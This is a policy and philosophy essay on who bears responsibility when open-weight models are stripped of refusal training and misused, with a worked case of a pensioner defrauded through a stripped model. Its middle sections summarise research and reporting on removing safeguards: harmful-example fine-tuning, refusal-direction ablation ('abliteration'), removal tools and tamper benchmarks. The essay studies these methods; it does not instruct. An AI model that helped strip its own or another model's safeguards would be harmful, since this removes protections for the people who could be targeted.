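# Developer responsibility for open-weight AI models after their safety training is removed

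## Open weights, refusal training and the kinds of responsibility

Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers that make it work. Most developers train their models to refuse to help with crimes, but anyone with the weights can remove that training and share the altered copy. When somebody later uses the copy to do harm, several people and organisations have been involved between the original training and the harm, and nobody has settled how to divide responsibility among them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, listed this question among the open problems for policymakers. Nine months later, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still treated it as open in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company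 that publishes the weights of its own models.

### Weights and the two ways of offering a model

A language model's weights determine how it turns the text a user types into a reply, and training adjusts those weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. The trained weights are stored in a file, however, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without repeating the training.

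A developer that hosts a model keeps the weights to itself. Users reach the model through a chat application or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), and every request passes through the developer's systems. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, close accounts, filter questions and answers, or replace the model. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares that episode with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

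A model can start as a hosted service and later become open-weight. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, began serving its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI. During those eleven days Moonshot could have made Kimi K3 unavailable to everyone, but since then it has been able to withdraw only its own service.

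People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is usually inaccurate because developers seldom publish the training code and data with the weights. Some developers also attach conditions to the licence, as Meta does with Llama. These differences matter to researchers and lawyers, but releasing the weights is enough for a developer to lose practical control of the model.

There are good reasons to publish model weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patient records on site, researchers can examine the model's internals, and speakers of a language that no large company serves can adapt it to their needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. Their capability makes them useful to criminals as well as to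 honest users.

### What safety training does

A model acquires most of its knowledge early in training, from large amounts of text. Safety training usually comes late. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it habitually declines such requests. This changes what the model tends to do far more than what it can do. A model that can draft a courteous letter from a bank to its customers can also draft a forged one, and safety training makes it less likely to do so when the request looks criminal.

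Refusal training is imperfect even in a model that nobody has altered. Tech Against Terrorism put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, two of which had already had their safety training removed, and varied the stated reason but not the technical content. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the models complied with 17 per cent of the requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42 per cent of those that claimed to be research. Refusal therefore depends partly on the reason a user gives, so the developer of a hosted model has reason to add filters and monitoring. A developer can also publish filters with open weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them switched off, whereas safety training is part of the weights themselves.

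Fine-tuning is one of the two main ways to undo refusal training in an open-weight model. It means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples, such as legal drafts or medical notes. If the examples show the model complying with harmful requests, it learns to stop refusing them.

Refusal-direction ablation involves no retraining. Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal in the chat models they studied depends on one signal in the model's internal activity, and that cancelling this signal largely stops the model from refusing.

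Neither method costs much, and either produces a stripped model, which is a copy of an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Practitioners often call models made by the second method "abliterated". People can also weaken a model's safety training without intending to. Tse and colleagues point to experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data had this effect.

### The people between training and harm

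The first party is the developer, which trained the model and chose to publish it. Developers may also set terms of use, though many do not. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform that stores and distributes model weights, and found an acceptable-use policy for only 106. Even developers with a policy can rarely tell who is breaking it.

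The next party is the modifier, the person or body that changes the weights, for whatever purpose. A modifier who wants to remove refusals can use software that other people have written. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, for example, developed a removal tool named Heretic and describes the safety training it removes as censorship. "It turns a model into an answering machine," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The maker of a removal tool may never handle the copy that causes harm, and may not know it exists.

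A host such as Hugging Face then makes the copy available to strangers. Its content policy forbids models whose purpose is to break into computer systems or write malicious code, but leaves open whether it allows a model that simply answers any request. Stokel-Walker found it hard to tell where Hugging Face draws the line in practice. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a stripped version of Z.AI's model GLM-5.3 that an uploader with the username Audnai had advertised for offensive hacking. A second stripped GLM-5.3 from Audnai, whose name did not mention offensive hacking, was still available in November. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated the two models differently.

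Some copies reach the public through a product. A builder may use a model in a chat application or sell access to it as a service, whether or not they know what an earlier modifier did to it. The user is last in the chain, and types the request and acts on the answer.

Few harms need all six roles, and one person can fill several. The division of labour still matters because it separates skill from motive. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model by their means, from ordinary users who never alter weights to teams with resources similar to a developer's. They stress that these groups interact. A capable team removes a model's safety training once and republishes the model, and users with no technical skill download it, so the person with the worst intentions may have done the least engineering. Casper and colleagues add that the successive changes to a model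 often take place in different countries, which makes it even harder to work out who should account for a harm.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about this chain tend to go wrong because "responsible" has several senses. In the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the philosopher Joel Feinberg separately catalogued them. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits the two with showing how easily writers slipped from one sense to another without noticing, and complains that many kept doing so. Four senses matter most here. A person responsible for a harm may have caused it, deserve blame for it, owe the victim an explanation or a remedy, or be legally liable, which means a court can punish them or order them to pay.

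A broken vase can illustrate the different kinds of responsibility. At a family lunch, a two-year-old pulls the vase off a shelf. She is responsible only in the sense that she caused the breakage, since nobody can sensibly blame her, ask her to account for herself or take her to court. An hour earlier, a guest had juggled the same vase to amuse the others and put it back undamaged. He deserves blame for his recklessness, although he broke nothing, has nothing to replace and need not fear a lawsuit. The child's father was out of the room, having left her with an aunt who had agreed to watch her. He did not break the vase and was not negligent, and quite possibly no court would make him pay, but everyone expects him to apologise and offer a replacement. The host's insurer has to pay because of a contract, although it had no part in the accident and has no fault to explain.

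These kinds of responsibility are not completely separate. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, argues that a person can be liable to blame only for something he must first answer for, so the juggling guest owes his host an explanation even if he does not owe him a vase. But a person can have to answer for something without being liable to blame for it. In Duff's example, you find your parked car badly damaged, and I tell you that I drove into it. You may demand an explanation before you know whether I was at fault. I might reply that I swerved to avoid a child, which is a justification, or that my steering failed although I had maintained the car conscientiously, which is an excuse. Both replies concede that I did the damage. If I say instead that Jones was driving, I deny that I have anything to answer for.

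Developers of open-weight models have the same range of replies, and each needs different support. Blaming the person who modified the model is a denial, which depends on whether another person's deliberate act relieves the developer of responsibility for the harm. A developer that points to the benefits of publishing weights is offering a justification. One that points to its testing and precautions is offering something closer to an excuse, and has to show that the precautions were adequate. If the denial fails, the developer may still succeed with one of the other replies.

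Duff describes a common analysis on which a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that it might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who lacks this knowledge. He flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but he may well not be to blame for it. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, can foresee that strangers will remove the model's safety training. It has full control over whether to publish the model, but no control over what the strangers do once it is published.

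The law sometimes holds people liable without fault. Under a British drugs statute of 1964, Duff notes, a person who reasonably took a packet for baking powder was guilty of possession if it held a prohibited drug. Duff thinks that unjust. The 1971 Act that replaced it let the accused escape conviction by proving that he neither knew nor suspected, nor had reason to suspect, that he had a prohibited drug. He still had to answer for the packet once the prosecution proved possession, but a good answer could clear him. A legislature could likewise require a developer to account for a release without making it liable for every misuse that follows.

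In the phrase "responsible release", the word has a fifth sense and means having a duty to take care in advance. Failing in that duty is one way to deserve blame, but a developer can meet every duty it has and still help cause a harm.

### A pensioner loses her savings

One invented case serves as the example throughout. A developer publishes the weights of a capable model. The model refuses to help with fraud, and the developer's terms forbid that use. Someone with no connection to the developer removes the model's refusal training and uploads the modified copy to a hosting site, where anyone can download it. A third person, who has never dealt with either of them, uses the copy to write messages to a pensioner, posing as a bank's security department, and to work out what to say as she grows suspicious. She believes the messages and transfers her savings to him.

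The fraudster is responsible in all four senses, and nothing about the model lessens his guilt. But he may be impossible to find or may have spent the money, and his guilt does not show that everyone else behaved well. Nor does it show that the developer owes the pensioner nothing, because being to blame and owing a remedy are different senses of responsibility. The developer's release was one cause of this fraud, since the stripped copy would not have existed without it, and the stranger's upload was another. That does not settle whether the developer is to blame, owes a remedy or is liable.

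Three questions remain. The first is who must answer for the pensioner's loss, and to what extent, when the fraudster cannot or will not. The second is whether the developer was wrong to publish the weights, which it might have been even if nobody had ever misused them. The third is whether nobody must answer for the loss, because the developer had lost control of the model by the time of the fraud and no one else can fairly take the developer's place. Philosophers call this last possibility a responsibility gap.

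## How safety training is removed and what control the developer loses

Whether the developer in the pensioner's case can plead that it had lost control depends partly on how easily a stranger could remove the model's safety training and on what the developer could still have done about the copy afterwards. Researchers and journalists have tested removal repeatedly since 2023, and for some capable models it now takes a few minutes and no special skill. Most of the controls a developer has over a hosted model stop working once strangers have the weights.

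### Why removal works

Safety training can be removed because the model still contains the knowledge it was trained to withhold. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that refusals are easy to strip because "the underlying capabilities stay in the parameters" (the weights).

Safety training is also shallow, in that it mainly changes the start of a model's answer. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of two models, Llama-2 and Gemma, with versions that had not yet had safety training. The versions differed mainly in the first few tokens of an answer, where a phrase such as "I cannot" appears.

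The researchers then gave 330 harmful instructions to the versions without safety training. Llama-2 produced harmful answers to 69 per cent of them and Gemma to 85 per cent. When the researchers made every answer begin with an apology and a refusal, the rates fell to about 2 and 1 per cent. These few words had nearly the same effect as safety training, because a text that opens by refusing seldom goes on to help. Safety-trained models almost never gave a harmful answer unprompted, but when the start of a harmful answer was already in place, they continued it harmfully more than half the time.

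Someone who modifies the model therefore has little to undo. When the same researchers fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2 to comply with harmful requests, six small updates to its weights raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. The largest changes again came at the start of the answer.

Because the knowledge survives, removing the safeguards from a more capable model makes more dangerous knowledge available. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures this by multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model complies with by its accuracy on questions about biology and computer security, before and after its safeguards are removed. For example, a model that answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly would score 0.04 if it complied with 5 per cent of dangerous requests, and 0.76 if it complied with 95 per cent after removal.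 A model with half that accuracy would go from 0.02 to only 0.38. In tests on two families of models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, the difference grew with size. However, the knowledge questions were multiple-choice and harmless in themselves, so a high score does not prove that a model could guide somebody through an attack.

Stripping a model's refusals can also change its behavior on harmless tasks. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), Aleksander Fafuła gave original and stripped models from two families a decision task that contained nothing to refuse. In both families, the stripped models differed from the originals in how optimistic their decisions were, and they used fewer words that express uncertainty. Their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, although the same group had stripped both by the same method. If a stripped model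 gives bad advice on a harmless subject, whoever stripped it may have introduced the fault without knowing it.

### How little effort it takes

One of the early demonstrations used a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2023 OpenAI let customers fine-tune it by uploading examples, but ran the training on its own machines and kept the weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) uploaded ten harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. They then tested the model on 330 other harmful instructions, covering eleven kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The share given the worst grade rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not stop the experiment. For Meta's open-weight Llama-2, ten examples raised the share from 0.3 to 50 per cent, and fifty examples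 raised it to 80 per cent.

In a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the same team noted that the altered models helped with tasks the ten examples had not covered. This suggested to them that fine-tuning had uncovered behaviour already in the model rather than teaching it anything new. They also argued that a hosted model with a fine-tuning service is nearly as risky as an open-weight model. The comparison is persuasive about how easily the safeguards can be removed, but less so about what can happen next, because OpenAI still held the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo and could have deleted it or changed the service for every customer.

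Removing safety training has proved almost as cheap for open-weight models far larger than the Llama-2 version in that experiment. *Guardrails Under Test* (Adam Hadley, CTC Sentinel, 2026) cites 2023 work in which researchers spent less than $200 to cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to roughly one per cent. In tests by Hadley's organisation, two models with their safety training removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests for help with terrorism.

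By May 2026, the Financial Times had removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, as part of an investigation with Alice, an AI security company. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' republished version of the story, reports that the altered model answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 produced code for stealing credit card details.

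Weidmann, whose removal tool the newspaper used, told its reporters that people had made more than 3,500 stripped models with the tool since its release the year before, and that those models had 13 million downloads. These are his own figures, and downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the models, since one person may download several or never run any. He also said he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that removal is a "known technical challenge facing all open models". This matters for blame because a developer that says so in public can hardly claim later that a stripped copy of its model surprised it.

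Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with ablated refusals in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 models there in July with labels indicating missing safeguards. The two reports used different labels, so they do not show how much the total grew between May and July. Neither count measures harm. Security researchers use stripped models in their work, and police may use them to simulate attacks. But Alice also found a cybercrime forum user asking how to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommending a removal tool.

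### Tests across many models

Single demonstrations do not show whether some models resist tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of tampering, with many variations, on each of 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for specific and convincing help. It excluded any attempt in which a model lost more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because an attempt could otherwise seem to succeed while ruining the model. In one such case, accuracy on the test fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

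For each of the 21 models, the researchers found at least one form of tampering that produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 and stayed within the limit. The extra defences made little difference, except for one that lowered the worst score somewhat but badly damaged the model's general abilities. However, some of the 21 models had fewer safeguards to lose. These include base models, which developers release before the training that usually teaches refusal, and a version of Mistral that already scored 0.64 before tampering.

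The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, although the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls them leading systems. In a first trial on larger models, Hossain and colleagues scored 0.86 with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 with 70 billion, both higher than the same method achieved on 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

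Evidence on the largest models is thinner. CTC Sentinel cites experiments that removed refusals from Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2, but warns that removal at this scale is uncertain and often makes the model perform worse. In July 2026 nobody outside Moonshot could say how its successor, Kimi K3, would respond. By November, Stokel-Walker reports, an uploader on Hugging Face was advertising an unrestricted version of the newer Kimi K3.1. Anthropic had also found by then that GLM-5.3, with its restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. The advertisement is weak evidence, but together with the controlled tests it gives a developer little reason to expect that size will protect a model.

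### Losing safeguards by accident

In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues also measured how much a modifier can weaken refusals by accident. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. (The starting rate was higher than in the test with ten harmful examples because the researchers used a different system prompt.) For Llama-2, the rate rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. The effect was smaller than that of deliberate removal, but a modifier who only wanted a more useful assistant would not have been looking for it.

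In a larger study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 versions of eight newer models by fine-tuning them on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Training on general instructions caused most of the increase, while training on maths problems and medical questions mostly left refusals intact. For example, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at first refused to explain how to rob a bank. After fine-tuning on 1,600 general examples it began to plan the robbery, but after the same amount of training on maths problems it still refused.

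However, the kind of data does not reliably predict whether fine-tuning will weaken refusals. Maths problems weakened them in one of the eight models. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on the same data several times, compliance differed by up to 26 percentage points because of chance variation in training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that medical questions lowered the refusal rate of the same Llama 3.1 model to between 62 and 67 per cent, whereas Cao and colleagues found almost no effect. The two teams used partly different harmful requests, which may explain some of the disagreement. A company that fine-tunes a model on innocent data therefore has to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

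Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. For each original model, they built a probe, a simple statistical test that uses this activity to sort requests into harmful and harmless, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activity from the end of the user's request, the probe sorted at least 97.7 per cent of requests correctly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. Using activity from just before the answer began, it typically missed 39 per cent of the harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. Fine-tuning had preserved the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests but weakened whatever turns that difference into a refusal. A probe can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Still, the result fits the evidence from deliberate removal,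 which also changes refusal but leaves the model's knowledge intact.

Fine-tuning can also remove safety training by accident, which complicates the question of responsibility. Suppose an insurance company fine-tunes the developer's model to write clear letters to customers, and publishes the result without checking whether it still refuses to help with fraud. If a fraudster downloads that version and uses it to defraud a pensioner, the developer can't blame someone who removed the safety training deliberately.

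### Control before and after release

Modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to a 2025 interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues). The developers of the original models cannot control that use. The control they have lost is easier to see if we imagine that the pensioner's fraudster had used a hosted model instead.

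Moonshot and other companies that offer their open-weight models as a service can monitor that service, and their software or staff might notice one account writing urgent bank warnings to a series of strangers. But a fraudster with a downloaded copy has no reason to use the service, and when he runs the copy on his own machine, his requests never reach the developer.

A hosted model can also have an output filter, a separate program that checks each reply before the user sees it. The filter might have caught the forged bank letter even if the fraudster had talked the model into writing it. With open weights the filter is optional, and Casper and colleagues call it trivial to disable, so the fraudster targeting the pensioner could turn it off.

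The developer of a hosted model can close the account of a customer it suspects of fraud and, if it checks identities, make it harder for that customer to return. Nobody needs an account with the developer to run a downloaded model, so closing a fraudster's account on the developer's own service would not stop his copy from working.

A developer can still patch an open-weight model after release, but it cannot make users adopt the patch. When OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update, users did not have to do anything. If testers found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could only publish a corrected version and urge people to switch. A hospital would probably switch, but someone who had chosen a copy with its safety training removed because it did not refuse requests would keep that copy.

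The most drastic control a developer has over a hosted model is to withdraw it completely, and governments can use this control too. CTC Sentinel cites the case of Anthropic's Fable 5, where the company could withdraw access when a government saw a security threat. The developer of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b can delete its own download page, which makes the model harder to find, but existing copies still work and their owners can share them.

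Hosting a model does not make it safe. WYSU notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence even with safeguards in place, and a developer may miss or ignore the warning signs. But a developer that hosts its model and learns of a fraud can usually do something to prevent the next one, and can fairly be asked why it did not. After an open release, the developer can fairly be asked this only about the few measures still available to it.

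A model's size can leave some control with the companies that host it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many to run on a home computer, so most people who want to use it must go through a company with the necessary machines. That company can monitor its customers and close their accounts. Hadley calls this a logistical barrier rather than a safety property of the model, since one willing company in a permissive country would be enough to bypass it. Smaller models can also write convincing fake letters from a bank.

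### What the developer can still do

Licence terms remain in force after release, and a developer can use them to forbid fraud or the removal of safeguards. They work best against an identifiable business with a reputation and assets to protect. Someone who uses the model to defraud a pensioner is already breaking the criminal law and will not be deterred by a licence.

A developer can also publish better versions. If a new model is more useful and its refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning more reliably, honest users will tend to switch to it, and fewer businesses will weaken their safeguards by accident. People who remove safeguards deliberately can switch too, and if Weidmann's account of Gemma 4 is accurate, they may need less than two hours to remove the new model's refusals.

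Finally, the developer can ask Hugging Face or another host to take down a stripped copy. The host may decline, or remove one copy and leave a similar one, as Hugging Face did with the stripped versions of GLM-5.3. Even a successful request does not help anyone the downloader has already cheated. It can still do some good, because many people who would download a stripped model could not or would not make one themselves. WYSU reports that Weidmann is working to keep his tool for removing safety training publicly available in case platforms begin taking down stripped models.

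## Whether the modifier's deliberate act relieves the developer

A developer asked to answer for the pensioner's lost savings would probably point first to the stranger who removed its model's safety training. He acted freely and against the developer's wishes, and he knew that the modified copy would stop refusing requests, since that was the point of the change. The developer could conclude that the stranger is responsible for the harm, alone or with the fraudster, and that it bears no responsibility itself.

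If this defence worked fully, it would protect careless developers as well as careful ones, because it does not depend on how carefully they tested a model or whether publishing it did any good. The modifier's act is a good reason not to treat the developer as if it had committed the fraud. But it does little to excuse the developer from answering for the release, particularly if the developer expected somebody to remove the model's safety training.

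### Where the defence comes from

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the idea its classic form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that they began with how people pick out one cause from the many conditions an event needs. A fire needs oxygen, but people who ask what caused it expect to hear about a short circuit or a dropped cigarette. Hart and Honoré thought that people look for either something abnormal or a free and deliberate human act.

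On their account, a later act cuts the connection between an earlier person and a harm if the later person acts freely and deliberately, knows what he is doing and means to exploit a situation that the earlier person created. This is so even if the later act was probable, so developers could admit that they expected somebody to remove a model's safety training and still use the defence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation in the Law* gives Honoré's reason for wanting some such limit. Without one, a student's success in an examination would belong equally to her parents, her teacher, her doctor and whoever paid her grant, and people would lose their sense of what they had achieved. The same goes for failures. But this argument also limits the credit that developers of open-weight models can claim. If a developer takes credit for a hospital's good use of its model, it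 claims a share in what other people freely did with the weights, so it can't then disown every fraud on the ground that other people freely committed it.

In 1981 the philosopher Alan Gewirth defended a purely moral version of the principle that a later person's act can relieve an earlier person of responsibility. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) explains his argument for students. In his example, terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse, and that the terrorists alone would then be responsible for the deaths, because their act comes between his refusal and the explosion. For the principle to apply, the later person must know the relevant circumstances and must either intend the harm or cause it recklessly.

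A later set of notes from Pomona College objects that the principle is too strong because it applies even when giving in would violate nobody's rights. If the terrorists had demanded only Abrams's hat and he had kept it, then under the principle he would still bear no responsibility for the deaths that followed, which is hard to believe. Abrams also has a stronger case than the developer for denying responsibility, because he gave the terrorists nothing they used.

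### Free, informed and against the developer's wishes

The modifier usually acts freely. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a study of intervening acts in criminal law, uses Joel Feinberg's test of how hard the earlier person pushed the later one. In one English case, a woman poured acid over her sleeping former lover. Many months later, in constant pain and with no hope of improvement, he asked doctors in Belgium to end his life, and they did. His request was informed and carefully considered, but the article attributes his death to his attacker as well, because only an extreme push could have led him to make it. The jury, however, convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, but not of murder.

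Publishing weights gives a modifier no push of that kind. Someone who regards safety training as censorship, as Philipp Emanuel Weidmann does, has his own motive for removing it. On this point, Feinberg's test favours the developer.

Feinberg also held that the more expectable a person's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break an earlier person's connection with the harm, even if it is voluntary. Hart and Honoré disagree, and the developer needs them to be right. One of the article's examples counts against them. A police officer fires at a suspect who is holding a hostage in front of himself, and kills the hostage. The officer's shot was deliberate and may have been negligent, but hardly anyone would say that it relieves the suspect of responsibility.

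A defender of Hart and Honoré could fairly reply that their principle concerns people who mean to bring about the harm, and the officer never meant to kill the hostage. But the developer can't use this reply to blame the modifier, who meant to produce a model that answers every request and may never have wanted anyone to lose money. The fraudster was the one who intended the fraud, and if his free act relieves the people who acted before him, it relieves the modifier as well as the developer. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who defended a strict version of the principle, accepted that only the last free agent and his accomplices are responsible for the result. A developer that relies on this principle has to say that only the fraudster is responsible for the pensioner's loss.

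Someone who runs a removal tool knows that the model will stop refusing. The insurance company that weakened a model's refusals by accident did not know, so its act cannot relieve the developer in the same way. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that modifiers may lack the information they need to recognise the risks of changing a model, and that the original developer can't predict every modification either. The second point is true of unusual changes, but any developer can now predict that people will remove refusals, and can warn businesses that ordinary fine-tuning may weaken them.

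The claim that the modifier acted against the developer's wishes is the weakest part of the defence. Many of the most popular open-weight models come with no acceptable-use policy, so their developers have not told modifiers what they object to. Even a clear prohibition proves only that the developer did not want the harm. Similarly, if a man lends his car to a friend who is known for racing, people may still ask why he lent it, even if he forbade the friend to race.

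Even if all three claims are true, it does not follow that the harm is attributable only to the modifier and the fraudster. Thomson (1987), in *Causality and Rights*, doubted that any outcome has just one cause. If Smith shoots Jones and Jones dies, the shooting caused his death, and so did the bullet lodging in his side and the bleeding that followed. She took Hart and Honoré to be describing when people will call something a cause, which often depends on whether they are looking for someone to blame. Summers argues from psychological experiments that people reason roughly as Hart and Honoré described. Many people would therefore probably find the developer's defence natural, but that does not show that it is fair to the pensioner.

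John Gardner raises a related difficulty in another encyclopedia entry, *Causation in the Law*. He argues that it is easy to see why a full account of a harm must include the later person, but harder to see why including him should remove the earlier one. If A pays B to kill an enemy, B plays the same part in the death as if he had acted on his own account, and A is still involved. One person's responsibility does not shrink because another's grows. The developer may have defrauded nobody, but it still has to account for its own actions.

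### What the developer could foresee

An outcome is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position, with the information available at the time, would have recognised it as a real possibility. Whether an outcome meets this test depends largely on how precisely it is described. A developer about to publish a capable model can foresee that somebody will remove its safety training. Because fraud is a common crime and often consists of writing convincing messages, the developer can also foresee that somebody will use a modified copy to commit it, though not who the offender or victim will be.

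The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists disagree about whether a person must be able to foresee the specific harm or only its type. Being able to foresee the type seems enough here. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that foreseeability matters because foreseeable results are among a person's reasons for not acting, while an outcome nobody could have expected gives no such reason. The developer's reason for caution is that people will lose their savings, and knowing the pensioner's name wouldn't strengthen it. Similarly, a driver has a reason not to speed through a village even without knowing which child may run into the road.

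Some theorists hold people responsible only for the type of harm whose risk they increased. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone wrongly blocks a path, forcing a walker to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If she falls in, the person who blocked the path is responsible for her injury. If a passer-by throws her in, most people would blame the passer-by, even though she was there only because the path was blocked. It is debatable whether falling in and being thrown in are different types of harm.

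Deliberate misuse is the risk that refusal training addresses. A developer that has trained its model to refuse to help with fraud has already identified fraud as something users may attempt, so it can't reasonably compare the fraudster to the passer-by and treat the fraud as unrelated to the dangers of release.

In May 2026, after the Financial Times and Alice had tested an altered version of Gemma 3, Google called the ablation of refusals a known challenge for all open models. It also said that its own models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch "to help prevent these kinds of troubling examples", according to The Irish Times, which reported both statements. Google had already released Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 by then, so the comments do not by themselves prove what it expected when it published them, although researchers had been demonstrating the removal of safety training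 since 2023.

Google referred to all open models, which was a fair point about its competence because other developers had not solved the problem either. This also weakens any claim of ignorance, since a problem known to affect every open model affects the next one too. Google did not concede that it foresaw any particular crime, but it did not need to foresee one to have a reason for caution.

Its reference to evaluations leaves open which model the evaluators tested. If they tested only the model that Google published, they learned little about the altered model that Google expected strangers to make. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that, before releasing open models, Meta assesses what they can do and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Testing capabilities reveals more about an altered model, because capabilities remain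 after someone removes the refusals. But a test for catastrophic risk would not stop the release of a model that can write a forged letter from a bank.

### Whether a removable safeguard is a precaution

A safeguard can be a precaution even if its maker expects some people to remove it. Medicine manufacturers expect adults to open child-resistant caps, but the caps still protect children. Similarly, safety training can stop someone who impulsively asks the original model for help with a crime and gives up when it refuses. The training also gives an honest business a safer model to start from.

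The comparison with a medicine bottle fails once somebody shares a copy of the model with its safety training removed. An adult who opens one bottle leaves all the others closed, but one modifier can make an unrestricted model available to anyone who finds the download page. Safety training then hinders a fraudster who targets a pensioner only by making him look for another copy. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing safeguards used to take a more informed and persistent person, and is now much easier for an average person. As removal gets easier, a developer can claim less credit for having trained its model to refuse.

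Safety training also makes it easier to establish who is to blame. A wax seal on a letter does little to keep people out, but whoever breaks it can't claim to have opened the letter by mistake. Similarly, someone who runs a tool to remove safety training knows that the developer did not intend the model to answer everything. The developer can fairly mention this when arguing that the modifier did wrong, but should not count it as protection for the pensioner, who is no safer because the modifier's guilt is easier to prove.

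### Causing, inducing, enabling and complicity

If the developer did not commit the fraud but still has something to answer for, its part needs to be described precisely. In the narrow sense used here, a person causes a harm by bringing it about without relying on anyone else's free choice. Gardner imagines a government department that drugs or hypnotises young offenders, who then vandalise some yachts. The department itself has damaged the yachts, much as if it had used a machine.

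Inducing a harm means giving someone a reason to do it, as A does when he pays B to kill. Enabling it means supplying the means or the opportunity, as C does when he sells B the gun. Gardner suggests that people bear more of the risk of what others do when they give them a reason to do it than when they merely give them an opportunity. A developer that publishes weights and forbids fraud enables the fraudster without inducing him. If it had advertised the model as a way to take money from pensioners, it would have induced him as well.

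Complicity is a moral charge that can apply to both inducers and enablers. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) use the word for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. They set three minimum conditions: the contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental, the helper must know that he is contributing, and he must know that the other person's act is wrong. Culpable ignorance, for which the helper is to blame, can take the place of knowledge.

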